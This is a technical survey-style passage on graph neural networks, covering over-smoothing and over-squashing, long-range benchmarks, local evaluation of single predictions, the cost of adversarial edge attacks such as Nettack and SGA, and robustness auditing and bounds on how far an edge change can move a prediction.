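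However, low resistance between two nodes does not ensure that influence gets from one to the other. *NearFormer* (2026) lists statistics for square lattices that wrap around at the edges. From the smallest lattice (256 nodes) to the largest (65,536), the average distance between nodes grows from 8 to 128 hops, while the average resistance rises only from 0.49 to 0.93. By the square-root rule, a network that averages over neighbours would need around 16,000 layers to spread its influence over 128 hops. Commute time, which is the resistance multiplied by twice the number of edges, reflects this difficulty better, rising from about 500 steps to about 244,000.

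### Over-smoothing and over-squashing

Attali and colleagues define *over-smoothing* as the largest difference between any two nodes' states shrinking to zero as layers are added. In a linear GCN with the mean normalisation, over-smoothing follows from the limit of the random walk. After enough layers, every node of the example graph takes nearly the same weighted average of the seven feature lists, so their states are nearly the same.

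*Over-squashing* is the loss of information as it travels to a single node. Alon and Yahav coined the word for their tree experiment, where one state of fixed length had to carry the contents of every leaf. Later work often uses it for any weak response to distant nodes. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica want researchers to stop using the word because it covers two problems. A *computational bottleneck* occurs when many messages flow into one state, and a *topological bottleneck* occurs when few edges connect parts of the graph. A square grid has a computational bottleneck but no topological one, and a hub has a computational bottleneck after a single layer.

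The same paper disputes that over-smoothing is inevitable. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica tracked several architectures on Cora over 50 random starts, measuring the total squared difference between linked nodes' states. For a GCN, this quantity shrank rapidly with depth, but it grew rapidly when they doubled the weight matrices. Doubling the weights only rescales the states, so it cannot make the classes harder to tell apart. When they divided the measure by the overall size of the states, the GCN's curve was almost flat in both cases. They also cite earlier work in which smoothing first draws the nodes of each class together, which helps classification, before any classes merge.

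Poor accuracy in a deep graph convolutional network is not enough to diagnose over-smoothing or over-squashing, because vanishing gradients and overfitting can cause the same drop.

### Over-squashing at two hops

Over-squashing can occur even in two-layer networks, so distance alone does not explain it. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (Mishayev, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the Two-Radius problem, in which a single central node is linked to *n* sources and *n* targets. Each source has an identifier and a label, each target has the identifier of one source, and every target must output the label of its own source. In theory, two layers are enough to solve this exactly.

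The difficulty is that the central node has to pass on every label at once. Shuffling the labels among the sources gives *n*! different instances with different correct answers, so the central node's states must be able to take *n*! different values. With *b*-bit numbers, the lengths of those states, added over all layers, must therefore come to at least

$$\frac{n}{2b}\,\log_2\frac{n}{2}$$

Mishayev and colleagues trained a GCN and three other message-passing networks with 10 to 200 sources, and accuracy fell as the number of sources grew. The best of these networks, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, could reach 90% with 200 sources after long training. A transformer that ignored the edges and let every node attend to every other scored 100% throughout.

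Their lower bound cannot explain this by itself. For 200 sources and 32-bit numbers, it requires a state of only 21 numbers, and the networks had states of 256 or 1,024. Mishayev and colleagues suspect that the harder part is learning to encode a large, unordered set of messages reliably in one state. No formula based on the graph would reveal that difficulty.

The usual warning signs are mostly absent. The resistance between a source and a target is 2 for every *n*, and the size of the gradients hardly changed in training. Adding more central nodes, which connects the graph better, did not help either, because all central nodes compute identical states. Each source's share of the influence on a target does shrink as *n* grows. Under the mean normalisation it is 1/(4*n* + 2), or about 0.12% with 200 sources. But the right source and the 199 wrong ones have the same share, so the influence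 distribution does not indicate which label the target needs.

In the companion task, Ring Transfer, a label has to travel *r* hops around a ring. Mishayev and colleagues prove that states of constant length are enough for any *r*, and find that the gradients fade as *r* grows. They conclude that fading with distance and crowding at a node are separate mechanisms.

Whether crowding many nodes' features through a thin connection hurts classification also depends on the nodes' classes. Rubin, Loomba and Jones (2025), in *Limits of message passing for node classification*, compare a thin connection shared by nodes of different classes with one that serves nodes of a single class. In the single-class case the signals reinforce each other, and the classifier may lose little.

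### The range of trained networks

Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, reduce an influence distribution to one number, the average hop distance weighted by influence:

$$\hat\rho_v = \sum_u I_v(u)\, d(v,u)$$

For *t* in the two-layer example, this *range* is (17 × 1 + 6 × 2)/36, or about 0.81 hops. A third layer raises it only to 0.91. The formula is the only one that meets three requirements: it counts only influence on the node in question, it equals *r* when a node depends on a single other node *r* hops away, and it averages separate dependencies in proportion to their strength.

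To test whether a trained network's range reflects its task, Bamberger and colleagues trained GCNs of several depths to reproduce five rounds of averaging on a line of nodes. The correct output depends on nodes up to five hops away, but the task's true range is 1.33. Networks with enough layers approached that value as their errors fell, while shallower ones stayed below it.

Bamberger and colleagues then trained six networks on three tasks that others had already labelled long-range. The tasks come from *Long Range Graph Benchmark* (2022), which selected its tasks by graph size and by whether the answer seemed to depend on distance or on the graph as a whole. In VOCSuperpixels, the network predicts what object each patch of an image belongs to, and in the two Peptides tasks it predicts properties of whole molecules. The table compares a GCN with GPS, which combines message passing with global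 attention, so that every node can draw on every other.

| | VOCSuperpixels | Peptides-func |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the GCN, in hops | 2.32 | 1.04 |
| Range of GPS, in hops | 9.15 | 19.08 |
| Average distance between two nodes | 10.74 | 20.89 |
| Average diameter | 27.62 | 56.99 |

On VOCSuperpixels, networks with a longer range scored better, which suggests that distant patches help. On both Peptides tasks, the message-passing networks had short ranges and did better than GPS and a pure transformer. Bamberger and colleagues infer that these tasks are largely local, although they note that later models with some long-range components have improved on Peptides-func. They measured range before the network pools all nodes into one prediction, so a range of one hop describes the individual node states, and the final prediction still uses every node in the molecule.

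The GPS ranges are close to the average distance between nodes, as they would be if attention were spread almost evenly. But global attention doesn't always produce a long range. On Cora, a two-layer transformer learned a range similar to that of a two-layer GCN.

Bianchi tested whether networks use information from as far away as they can reach. In one task, a node on a path must copy one of five labels from a marked node some hops away and ignore three decoys. He trained the networks on distances of 2 to 10 hops, and almost all scored at least 99.6% at each of those distances. At 15 hops, four networks that could reach 20 hops scored about 20%, which is chance. Another, whose filters use positive and negative terms, scored 95% at 20 hops and fell to chance at 21, just outside its receptive field. Since no network was trained on distances above 10, the test measures whether the skill extends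 to new distances, not whether those four could have learned 15 hops from examples.

### Tasks built to need distant nodes

Doubts about the older benchmarks have led to new ones in which it is known in advance how far information must travel. Miglior, Tolloso and colleagues (2025) generated 10,080 graphs with diameters from 17 to 40, including lines, grids and trees with deliberate bottlenecks, for *Can You Hear Me Now?*. The networks must predict each node's distance from a marked node, each node's *eccentricity* (its distance to the farthest node), or the graph's diameter. Two further tasks concern the charges and energies of molecules.

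*Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization* (2026) reports that one recurrent message-passing network, trained on the distance task at 1 to 21 hops, had an error of 0.18 at those distances and 5.18 at 22 to 40 hops.

City-Networks uses the road maps of Paris, Shanghai, Los Angeles and London, with junctions as nodes. *Improving the Effective Receptive Field of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2025) reports that these graphs have diameters from 100 to more than 400 hops, and *HOPPER* describes the labels as accessibility classes based on eccentricity.

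The lattices that *NearFormer* describes come from a third benchmark, based on physics. Each node's energy depends on all other nodes, with a strength that decays with distance. The formula for this decay is known, so it is possible to calculate how well a given kind of network could do. *Spectral Limits of Polynomial Graph Filters on the Long-Range Ising Model Benchmark* (2026) fitted a filter built only from repeated sums over neighbours and given the same functional form as the answer. Its error was 52 times lower than that of the best published graph network. Repeated local steps can therefore express far more of this long-range task than trained networks have learned.

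Evidence from real molecules is more modest. Bianchi paired atoms from different molecules whose surroundings are identical up to two, three or four bonds, and tested whether trained networks could tell which atom has the larger charge. Given only the identical surroundings, no network can do better than chance. Given the complete molecules, the network that improved most was right 69% of the time. A three-layer network stayed at 50% on the pairs that match up to three or four bonds, because all the information it could use was the same for both atoms.

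## Computing one prediction from its neighbourhood

A *k*-layer network classifies a node using only the nodes within *k* hops of it. This limit kept Bianchi's three-layer network from telling closely matched atoms apart, but it can also save a lot of computation, because only those nodes need to be fetched and run through the network. This method, called *local evaluation*, suits both attackers and defenders, who often care about one node at a time.

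### From subgraph to prediction

For a GCN and a target *t*, local evaluation takes four steps:

1. Search outward from *t* and collect every node within *k* hops, along with its features.
2. Collect the edges among these nodes, and look up each node's degree in the full graph.
3. Run the layers on this piece with the trained weights, using the full-graph degrees in the normalisation.
4. Read off the row for *t*.

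For a two-layer network, the piece cut from the example graph contains nodes *t*, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and four edges. Node *c* keeps its degree of 3 from the full graph, although the piece omits its link to *e*. The linear surrogate therefore gives the nodes' features the same weights as it would on all seven nodes: 0.361 for *t*, 0.340 for *b*, 0.168 for *a*, 0.102 for *d* and 0.083 for *c*.

The output also has rows for the other four nodes. The rows for *b* and *d* happen to be right, because the piece contains every node within two hops of them. The rows for *a* and *c* are wrong because the piece leaves out *e*, which is two hops from *a* and one hop from *c*.

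The result for *t* is exact, apart from rounding, if the subgraph contains the whole *k*-hop neighbourhood, the degrees come from the full graph, and no layer uses a quantity computed over all nodes. Messages along edges between two nodes that are both *k* hops away do not reach *t*, so a program can skip these edges once it has the degrees.

### What it costs

We can measure the work by counting messages, including the one each node sends itself along its self-loop. A full pass over the example graph takes 19 messages per layer, or 38 for two layers. Local evaluation of *t* takes 12, because the first layer updates only *t*, *a* and *b* (3 + 4 + 2 messages) and the second updates only *t* (3 messages).

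On a large graph the gap is much wider. If $d$ is the average degree, a local evaluation of $k$ layers uses about $d^k$ edges, while a full pass uses every edge at every layer. PubMed has 44,324 edges and an average degree of 4.5, so a two-layer local evaluation uses about 20 edges. Reddit has 11.7 million edges and an average degree of about 100, so the same evaluation uses about 10,000.

These estimates are low for graphs with hubs, since a node's neighbours tend to have more links than the average node. Chen and colleagues counted 60 nodes within two hops on PubMed, three times what $d^2$ suggests. On dense graphs, the saving shrinks quickly as layers are added. On Reddit, the estimate is a million edges for three layers and 100 million for four, which is more than the graph has.

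A program that recomputes a neighbour's state each time it needs it can do far more work than this, because it computes every message in the tree that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica describe, which has one entry for every walk. For a ten-layer network on a square grid, that is about 12 million messages, whereas a program that stores each state after computing it once needs 3,350.

Fetching data, rather than arithmetic, took most of the running time when Bojchevski, Gasteiger and colleagues (2020) trained networks at Google on graphs spread over many machines, as reported in *Scaling Graph Neural Networks with Approximate PageRank*. Sampling only some of the neighbours does not necessarily reduce the time spent fetching data. One method they tested has to fetch all of a node's neighbours before deciding which are important enough to keep, and it ran no faster than an ordinary two-hop network.

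Local evaluation also loses its advantage when someone needs many predictions. Evaluating all seven nodes of the example graph separately takes 74 messages, about twice as many as a full pass, because predictions for neighbouring nodes depend on many of the same states. On Reddit, a full two-layer pass takes less computation than separate evaluation beyond about 4,600 predictions, or 2% of the posts. *RIPPLE++* (2026) calls the two approaches vertex-wise and layer-wise inference. Layer-wise inference computes the first-layer states of all nodes, then the second-layer states, so it never computes a state twice.

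*Accurate and Scalable Graph Neural Networks via Message Invariance* (2025) explains that layer-wise inference can process nodes in batches and still give exact results. Its experiments do not use this method because it computes states for far more nodes than those being evaluated.

If the graph does not change, the fastest way to serve predictions is to run one full pass and then look up the stored results. A new edge makes the stored predictions for nearby nodes out of date, and *RIPPLE++* presents a framework for updating predictions incrementally as the graph changes.

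### Testing an edge change in constant time

On Cora, a direct attack on the prediction for *t* has about 2,700 possible edge changes at each step, one for each of the other papers. Nettack, the attack by Zügner and colleagues, can test them all because changing one edge alters very little of the calculation.

Each entry of $\hat A^2$ adds up the two-step walks between two nodes, grouped by the node *w* in the middle. Let $\tilde a_{uw}$ be 1 if *u* and *w* are linked or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. The degrees of the two end nodes are the same for every walk, so they can move outside the sum:

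$$\sqrt{\deg(u)\deg(v)}\;(\hat A^2)_{uv} = \sum_w \frac{\tilde a_{uw}\,\tilde a_{wv}}{\deg(w)}$$

Now add or remove the edge *m*–*n*. A term in the sum changes only if the degree of *w* changes, or if *w* gains or loses its link to *u* or *v*. Only *m* and *n* change degree, and only they gain or lose a link, so *w* must be one of them. All the other terms stay as they were. With primes marking values after the change,

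$$(\hat A'^2)_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\deg'(u)\deg'(v)}}\left[\sqrt{\deg(u)\deg(v)}\,(\hat A^2)_{uv} + \sum_{w\in\{m,n\}}\left(\frac{\tilde a'_{uw}\tilde a'_{wv}}{\deg'(w)} - \frac{\tilde a_{uw}\tilde a_{wv}}{\deg(w)}\right)\right]$$

The right-hand side uses only the old entry, a few degrees and a few zeros and ones, so the update takes the same time on a graph of any size. Zügner and colleagues prove a longer form of the formula that lists the self-loop terms separately.

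Suppose the attacker adds *t*–*f* to the example graph. The old (*t*, *f*) entry is zero. The degree of *t* rises from 3 to 4 and that of *f* from 2 to 3. Two walks now connect the nodes, one that waits at *t* before crossing the new edge and one that crosses first and waits at *f*, so

$$(\hat A'^2)_{tf} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\cdot 3}}\left(\frac14+\frac13\right) \approx 0.168$$

Recomputing the whole matrix gives the same number. Node *e* is now two hops from *t*, and the formula gives it a weight of 0.096. The formula also lowers the weight of *b* from 0.340 to 0.265.

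To turn a new row into class scores, the attacker multiplies it by $XW$, which needs computing only once because edge changes don't affect it. The row has non-zero entries only for nodes within two hops, about 37 on average on Cora. Testing every possible edge at one target therefore takes about 100,000 entry updates, while rerunning the two-layer network on the whole graph for each candidate would take about 73 million messages.

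Features are even easier to test. For a given wrong class, flipping one word at node *u* changes the score difference by $(\hat A^2)_{tu}$ times the difference between that word's two class weights. The same word is therefore worth 3.3 times as much at *b* as at *d*. The check that keeps the degree distribution plausible also takes constant time, since it depends on sums over nodes and an edge change alters only two degrees. In total, Nettack's running time is proportional to

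$$\Delta\cdot|\mathcal A|\cdot(N\cdot n_2 + D)$$

where $\Delta$ is the budget, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of nodes the attacker controls, *N* the number of nodes in the graph, $n_2$ the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood and *D* the number of features.

The constant-time formula is exact only for the linear surrogate. In a GCN with ReLU, a new edge changes the inputs to the ReLU and may switch units on or off, so the attacker has to recompute the affected states. Local evaluation still limits that work to the neighbourhood.

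### Attacking with only the subgraph loaded

Nettack keeps the whole graph in memory and tries every node as the other end of a new edge. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) introduces SGA (simplified gradient-based attack), which avoids both.

SGA trains the linear surrogate on the full graph, then extracts the *k*-hop subgraph around the target, keeping the full-graph degrees so that the surrogate's prediction stays exact. It treats each edge as a number between 0 and 1 and computes the gradient, which is how fast the attacker's objective would grow if that number increased. One backward pass through the subgraph gives the gradients of all its edges. Good changes are adding a missing edge with a large positive gradient or removing an existing edge with a large negative one. SGA makes the best change, recomputes the gradients and repeats until it has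 used up the budget.

The subgraph contains no nodes from farther away, so SGA has to add candidates for new edges. It takes them from the class that the surrogate ranks second for the target, and keeps those with the largest gradients, one for each change in the budget. Li and colleagues also divide the class scores by 5 before the softmax. Without this, the surrogate often gives its predicted class a probability so close to 1 that the gradients almost vanish.

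Adding an edge can make the subgraph too small. Suppose SGA brings in *f* as a candidate for *t* and then adds *t*–*f*, which puts *e* within two hops of *t*. If the subgraph leaves out *e*, the surrogate gives *e* a weight of zero instead of 0.096, and the prediction no longer matches that of the full graph. SGA therefore adds each neighbour of the new node that is now within *k* hops of *t*, along with the edge that leads to it. If an influencer attack adds *b*–*f* instead, *f* is two hops from *t* and *e* is three, so *e* can stay out. Cutting an edge never requires this step, since nodes that lose their last path of at most *k* hops to *t* stop contributing.

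Li and colleagues timed both attacks in 2020 on 1,000 targets per graph, with a budget equal to each target's degree. The times below are average seconds per target and exclude training the surrogate.

| Graph | Nodes | Average degree | Nettack, direct | SGA, direct | Nettack, influencer | SGA, influencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3.5 | 0.72 | 0.006 | 2.1 | 0.008 |
| Cora | 2,485 | 4.1 | 1.15 | 0.011 | 4.0 | 0.012 |
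| PubMed | 19,717 | 4.5 | 39.5 | 0.020 | 120.8 | 0.021 |
| Reddit | 232,965 | 100 | failed | 12.2 | failed | 14.6 |

On PubMed, SGA was almost 2,000 times faster in direct attacks and more than 5,700 times faster in influencer attacks, with broadly similar success rates. Influencer attacks slow Nettack down because every controlled node brings its own list of possible edges. For a two-layer surrogate with these budgets, Li and colleagues predict a speed-up of about

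$$\frac{|\mathcal A|\,N}{d^2 + d\,|\mathcal A|}$$

For direct attacks on Citeseer this gives 134, close to the measured 120.

Some of the speed-up comes from testing fewer edges rather than from locality. Nettack considers every node as a partner, while SGA considers only a few nodes of one class. Running time also depends heavily on density. Reddit has 12 times as many nodes as PubMed, but a direct attack on it took about 600 times as long, because Reddit's two-hop neighbourhoods are hundreds of times larger and the attack budgets grow with degree.

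A few more layers can make even the subgraph too large. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, ran SGA on Products, a graph of 2.4 million nodes with an average degree of about 50. The attack sometimes needed more than 11 GB of memory with three message-passing steps, and typically more than 32 GB with four. They attribute this to hubs, since one very well-connected node among the neighbours can bring a large fraction of the graph into the subgraph.

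### Keeping only the most important nodes

When a node's full neighbourhood doesn't fit in memory, part of it can be left out, but this can change the prediction. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests the extreme case by running one trained GCN on Cora twice, with all the edges and with none. It compares the two sets of class probabilities by their KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence can be above zero even for nodes in the training set, so good training performance doesn't guarantee that a prediction will stay the same when part of the neighbourhood is left out.

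A better approach is to choose what to drop. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025) uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide credit among contributors, to choose which edges to drop. Bojchevski and colleagues instead designed a network, PPRGo, that uses only a small, fixed number of nodes for each prediction.

PPRGo first uses a neural network to turn each node's own features into class scores, without using the graph. It then predicts the class of *t* by taking a weighted sum of these scores over the nodes that matter most to *t* and applying a softmax, instead of stacking message-passing layers. The weights are *personalised PageRank* scores, which measure how often a random walk visits each node in the long run if it returns to *t* with probability $\alpha$ at every step. A higher $\alpha$ keeps the walk closer to *t*. Bojchevski and colleagues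 used 0.25 on most graphs.

Every node that the walk can reach has a score above zero, so the receptive field is unlimited in principle, but in practice a few nodes have most of the total score. On a citation graph of 12.4 million papers, the top 32 nodes had more than half of the score on average, and accuracy stopped improving at about 32 nodes. The highest-scoring nodes need not be the nearest, so a prediction can use a node several hops away without loading everything in between.

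Finding the top nodes is also a local calculation. The *push* algorithm gives each node a score and a residual, which is the part of the walk still to be distributed. All scores and residuals start at zero, except the residual of *t*, which starts at $\alpha$. At each step, the algorithm picks a node *v* whose residual exceeds $\alpha\,\varepsilon\deg(v)$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the precision. It adds that residual to the score of *v*, divides a fraction $1-\alpha$ of it equally among the neighbours, adding each share to that neighbour's residual, and sets the residual of *v* to zero. It stops when no residual exceeds its threshold.

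On the example graph without self-loops, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and a coarse $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the algorithm stops after five pushes, on *t*, *a*, *b*, *t* and *b*, without reaching *e* or *f*. The scores are 0.34 for *t*, 0.09 for *a* and 0.13 for *b*, while the exact values are 0.43, 0.23 and 0.16. The approximation therefore puts *a* and *b* in the wrong order, and correcting this requires a smaller $\varepsilon$.

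The number of edges followed has a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the graph. Each push on *v* follows $\deg(v)$ edges and lowers the total residual by at least $\alpha^2\varepsilon\deg(v)$. The total starts at $\alpha$, so the pushes together follow at most $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ edges. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, which Bojchevski and colleagues used in their main comparison, the limit is 40,000 edges per target.

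On a version of the citation graph with 10.5 million papers, PPRGo took 99 seconds to train and predict all test nodes on one machine, while two other scalable networks had not finished after 24 hours. Keeping only 32 nodes seems to reduce accuracy by a small amount. PPRGo scored 61.0% on Cora-Full, a larger version of Cora, against 62.8% for a similar model that spreads scores over the whole graph. On PubMed the scores were 75.2% and 76.9%, a smaller gap than the variation between runs.

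For the large batch of test nodes, Bojchevski and colleagues spread the class scores over the whole graph in one to three rounds of averaging. With many targets, this takes less computation than calculating separate PageRank scores for each node. Because of homophily, they could also skip the neural network for nine out of ten nodes and lose only about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy.

PPRGo makes attacks on single nodes cheap to compute as well, although an edge change can now affect every score of the target. Geisler and colleagues attack only the links through which the target receives information, so the change affects only one row of the walk's step probabilities. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard result for updating the inverse of a matrix, then gives the target's new scores directly. Let $\pi_u$ be the list of scores for a walk that restarts at *u*, and let $\delta_u$ be the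 change in the probability of stepping from *t* to *u*. Then

$$\pi'_t = \pi_t + \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\pi_t(t)}{\alpha-(1-\alpha)\,g(t)}\;g, \qquad g = \sum_u \delta_u\,\pi_u$$

The sum covers only the old and new neighbours of *t*, because $\delta_u$ is zero for every other node. In the example graph, if *t* gains a one-way link from *f*, the probabilities of its neighbours *a* and *b* each fall from 1/2 to 1/3, and that of *f* rises from 0 to 1/3. The score of *f* for *t* rises from 0.014 to 0.141, and the score of *t* itself falls from 0.428 to 0.354. If we keep only the top entries of each list, the amount of computation depends on the number of candidate links and the length of the lists, but not on the number of nodes in the graph.

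Geisler and colleagues used this to attack single targets in a graph of 111 million papers and 1.6 billion links. The attack took up about 2.8 GB of memory on an 11 GB graphics card. Each round took about 15 seconds, so the 30 rounds they found sufficient would take roughly seven minutes per target. Each round works with a random block of 2,500 possible links, keeps the promising ones and replaces the rest with new random draws, so the attack never tests most of the 111 million possible partners. When they recalculated the target's scores from the altered graph afterwards, the results usually differed negligibly from the updated scores.

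These figures apply to PPRGo. An attack on an ordinary GCN still has to handle the full *k*-hop neighbourhood, and Geisler and colleagues ran into that limit on graphs larger than Products.

### Auditing single nodes

The owner of a network has the graph, the weights and the labels, which the strongest attacks require. Geisler and colleagues therefore consider such attacks practical for defenders, who can use them to estimate how a network would behave in the worst case. A payment company could run them against its most important accounts to see how few edge changes would alter each prediction.

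Local evaluation determines how many nodes such an audit can cover. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured, SGA could check every node in PubMed in under seven minutes, while Nettack would need nine days. SGA would need about 33 days to check every post in the Reddit dataset, so an auditor would have to choose a subset or use many machines.

A failed attack does not prove that a node is safe, since SGA and the attack by Geisler and colleagues both skip most possible edges. *Verification* is the harder problem of determining whether any permitted set of changes could alter the prediction. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) does this by treating every edge the attacker might change as undecided and settling them one at a time. For a single target, it starts with the undecided edges closest to that node. If the graph is disconnected,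 it considers only the piece that contains the target.

The search can also settle some edges without trying them when each node has its own limit on changes. Suppose a node has five links that the attacker could cut, but the limit for that node is two. Once the search has cut two, the other three must stay, so it doesn't have to try all eight combinations of keeping and cutting them.

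## How far an edge change reaches and how much it can do

Most edge changes in a large graph cannot alter a given prediction, so a verifier does not have to try every edge. A short proof identifies the changes that can, and the degrees of a few nodes limit how much those changes can alter the prediction.

### The reach rule

In a GCN with *k* layers and fixed weights, adding or deleting the edge *m*–*n* can change the output at node *t* only if *m* or *n* is close enough to *t*. The limit is *k* − 1 hops under the mean normalisation and *k* hops under the symmetric normalisation. Hops can be counted before or after the change, because a shortest path from *t* to the nearer of the two nodes never uses the edge *m*–*n*.

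The proof for the mean uses the rows of $\hat M$. Row *v* contains the weights used to average *v* with its neighbours, each equal to 1/deg(*v*), so changing the edge *m*–*n* alters only rows *m* and *n*. *GCON* (2024), a method for training graph networks without revealing individual links, relies on the same fact.

We prove by induction that, after $\ell$ layers, the change does not affect the state of *v* if *m* and *n* are both at least $\ell$ hops from *v*. For $\ell = 0$ the states are the features, which the attacker has not changed. Now suppose the claim holds for $\ell$, and that *m* and *n* are at least $\ell + 1$ hops from *v*. Then *v* is neither *m* nor *n*, so its row of weights is unchanged. Its neighbours are at least $\ell$ hops from *m* and *n*, so their states are unchanged too. The new state of *v* is therefore the same as before. Setting $\ell = k$ gives the rule.

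Under the symmetric normalisation, the rows of *m*'s neighbours also change, because the weight they give *m* depends on *m*'s degree. The same induction works if *m* and *n* start one hop farther away, so that neither is a neighbour of *v*. The dependence on degree makes it harder for software to keep predictions up to date on a changing graph. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incremental GNN Embedding Computation on Streaming Graphs* that earlier systems could reuse old sums in simpler models, but recomputed over all neighbours for a GCN.

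The *k* − 1 rule holds for layers that take a sum or a maximum over neighbours and for layers that learn an attention weight for each neighbour, because they update *v* using only its neighbours and their states.

The same proof covers several changes at once if *m* and *n* are replaced by the ends of all the changed edges. If the changes affect *t*, at least one of those ends must lie within *k* − 1 hops of *t* in the original graph, or within *k* for the symmetric rule. The other changes need not meet this condition. In a two-layer mean network on the example graph, deleting *e*–*f* does not affect *t*. But if the attacker also adds *t*–*f*, the first-layer state of *f* reaches *t*, and deleting *e*–*f* raises the weight of *f* in that state from 1/3 to 1/2. Testing changes one by one against the original graph would miss this pair.

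Hop distance is the same in both directions, so the rule also gives the nodes that one edge change can affect. In a two-layer mean network, deleting *c*–*e* can affect only *a*, *c*, *e* and *f*. Under the symmetric normalisation it can also affect *t* and *d*, so *b* is the only node it cannot affect.

*RIPPLE++* measured how many nodes an update affects in a three-layer network on large graphs. A single update affected 0.06% of the nodes in Arxiv, a citation graph, or about 100 papers. On the much denser Products graph, it affected 0.7%, or about 17,000 nodes. With 100 updates at once, the shares rose to 2.2% on Arxiv and about 37% on Products. Few of these nodes may change class, since a node's state can change without changing its prediction.

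### Adding an edge and deleting one

Deleting edges cannot bring new nodes into the receptive field of *t*. In the linear surrogate, the output of *t* is a sum, with non-negative weights, of the class scores that the nodes in its field get from their own features. Deletions can change the weights but never make them negative. So if every node in the field scores higher for the correct class than for any other, the correct class still scores highest at *t* however many edges the attacker deletes.

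One added edge is enough to break this guarantee. Under the reach rule, one end of the new edge must be near *t*, but the other end can be any node in the graph, so the attacker can choose a node from whichever class is most useful.

On Cora, an average target has about five papers within one hop, counting itself, and each could gain a link to any of the roughly 2,700 other papers in the graph. In a two-layer mean network, only these additions can affect the target's prediction. They number about 13,000 of the 3.7 million possible, so locality rules out more than 99% of additions.

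For this reason, locality does not strengthen the robustness proofs of Schuchardt and colleagues when the attacker can add edges anywhere, although it helps a lot for deletions and feature changes. They also describe edge additions as inherently harder to handle and less relevant in practice. Additions are harder to handle, but it is doubtful that they are less relevant for fraud, where an attacker can add an edge much more easily than delete someone else's.

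Guarantees against edge deletion can also be useful when the attacker adds edges. Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, assume that the attack has already happened and that the observed graph contains some inserted edges. Deleting those edges would give the clean graph. If no permitted set of deletions changes a prediction, the inserted edges cannot have changed it either. The guarantee doesn't cover edges added later. Zügner and Günnemann also report that, on a citation graph, a single edge change can alter the predicted labels of up to 11% of nodes.

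### How far one new edge can move the output

The size of an edge change's effect is easiest to derive for the linear two-layer model with mean normalisation. This model averages the features of each node *v* and its neighbours to get $y_v$, then averages $y_v$ over *t* and its neighbours to get $z_t$. The class scores of *t* are $z_t W$. If every feature vector has length at most *B*, so does any average of them, and any two such averages differ by at most 2*B*.

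Suppose the attacker adds the edge *t*–*u*, and let deg(*t*) be the degree before the change, counting the self-loop. Node *t* now averages over one more state, $y'_u$. Its own first-layer state also changes, because it now includes the features of *u*. Subtracting the old output from the new one gives

$$z'_t - z_t = \frac{(y'_u - z_t) + (y'_t - y_t)}{\deg(t)+1}, \qquad y'_t - y_t = \frac{x_u - y_t}{\deg(t)+1}$$

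Each difference between two averages is at most 2*B*, so

$$\lVert z'_t - z_t\rVert \;\le\; 2B\left(\frac{1}{\deg(t)+1} + \frac{1}{(\deg(t)+1)^2}\right)$$

If the attacker instead links *u* to *a*, a neighbour of *t*, then *t* keeps the same neighbours and only the state of *a* changes:

$$z'_t - z_t = \frac{x_u - y_a}{\deg(t)\,(\deg(a)+1)}, \qquad \lVert z'_t - z_t\rVert \;\le\; \frac{2B}{\deg(t)\,(\deg(a)+1)}$$

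In the example graph, deg(*t*) is 3 and deg(*a*) is 4. Adding a neighbour to *t* can move *t*'s output by at most 0.625*B*, while adding one to *a* can move that output by at most 0.133*B*, less than a quarter as much. An edge between two neighbours of *t* changes both of their states, so their limits add. For *a*–*b*, the limits are 0.133*B* through *a* and 0.222*B* through *b*, or 0.356*B* together.

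The same formula covers deletions, since deleting an edge is the reverse of adding it. The formula then uses the degree after the deletion, which is one lower than the current degree. Deleting an edge of *t* can move the output by at most 0.889*B*, and deleting *a*–*c* by at most 0.167*B*. Both limits are higher than for an addition in the same place, because the average is taken over fewer neighbours.

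*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same linear model to compare direct and indirect changes. It assumes that a node's features indicate its class and that nodes have at least as many neighbours of their own class as random wiring would give. Under these assumptions, the attacker gains only by adding links to other classes or removing links within the class, and direct changes do more damage than indirect ones.

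Zhu and colleagues' formulas, however, make the gap between direct and indirect changes look small. If all neighbours share the target's class, a direct change to a node with two links is only 4/3 times as damaging as an indirect one. To keep the algebra simple, they hold the normalisation fixed and give an indirect change a weight of one over a single degree. In $\hat M^2$ the weight is the product of two such fractions, one for each hop, which is why the limits above differ by a factor of almost five.

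### The same changes as influence shares

Influence distributions show which nodes the movement comes from. Adding the edge *t*–*f* or *a*–*f* to the example graph changes each node's share of the influence on *t* as follows.

| Node | Original graph | With *t*–*f* | With *a*–*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | 36.1% | 33.3% | 34.4% |
| *a* | 19.4% | 12.5% | 17.8% |
| *b* | 27.8% | 18.8% | 27.8% |
| *c* | 8.3% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
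| *d* | 8.3% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| *e* | 0 | 8.3% | 0 |
| *f* | 0 | 14.6% | 6.7% |

With the edge *t*–*f*, nodes *e* and *f* together have 11/48 (23%) of the influence. With the edge *a*–*f*, node *f* is two hops from *t* and has 1/15, while *e* is three hops away and has none.

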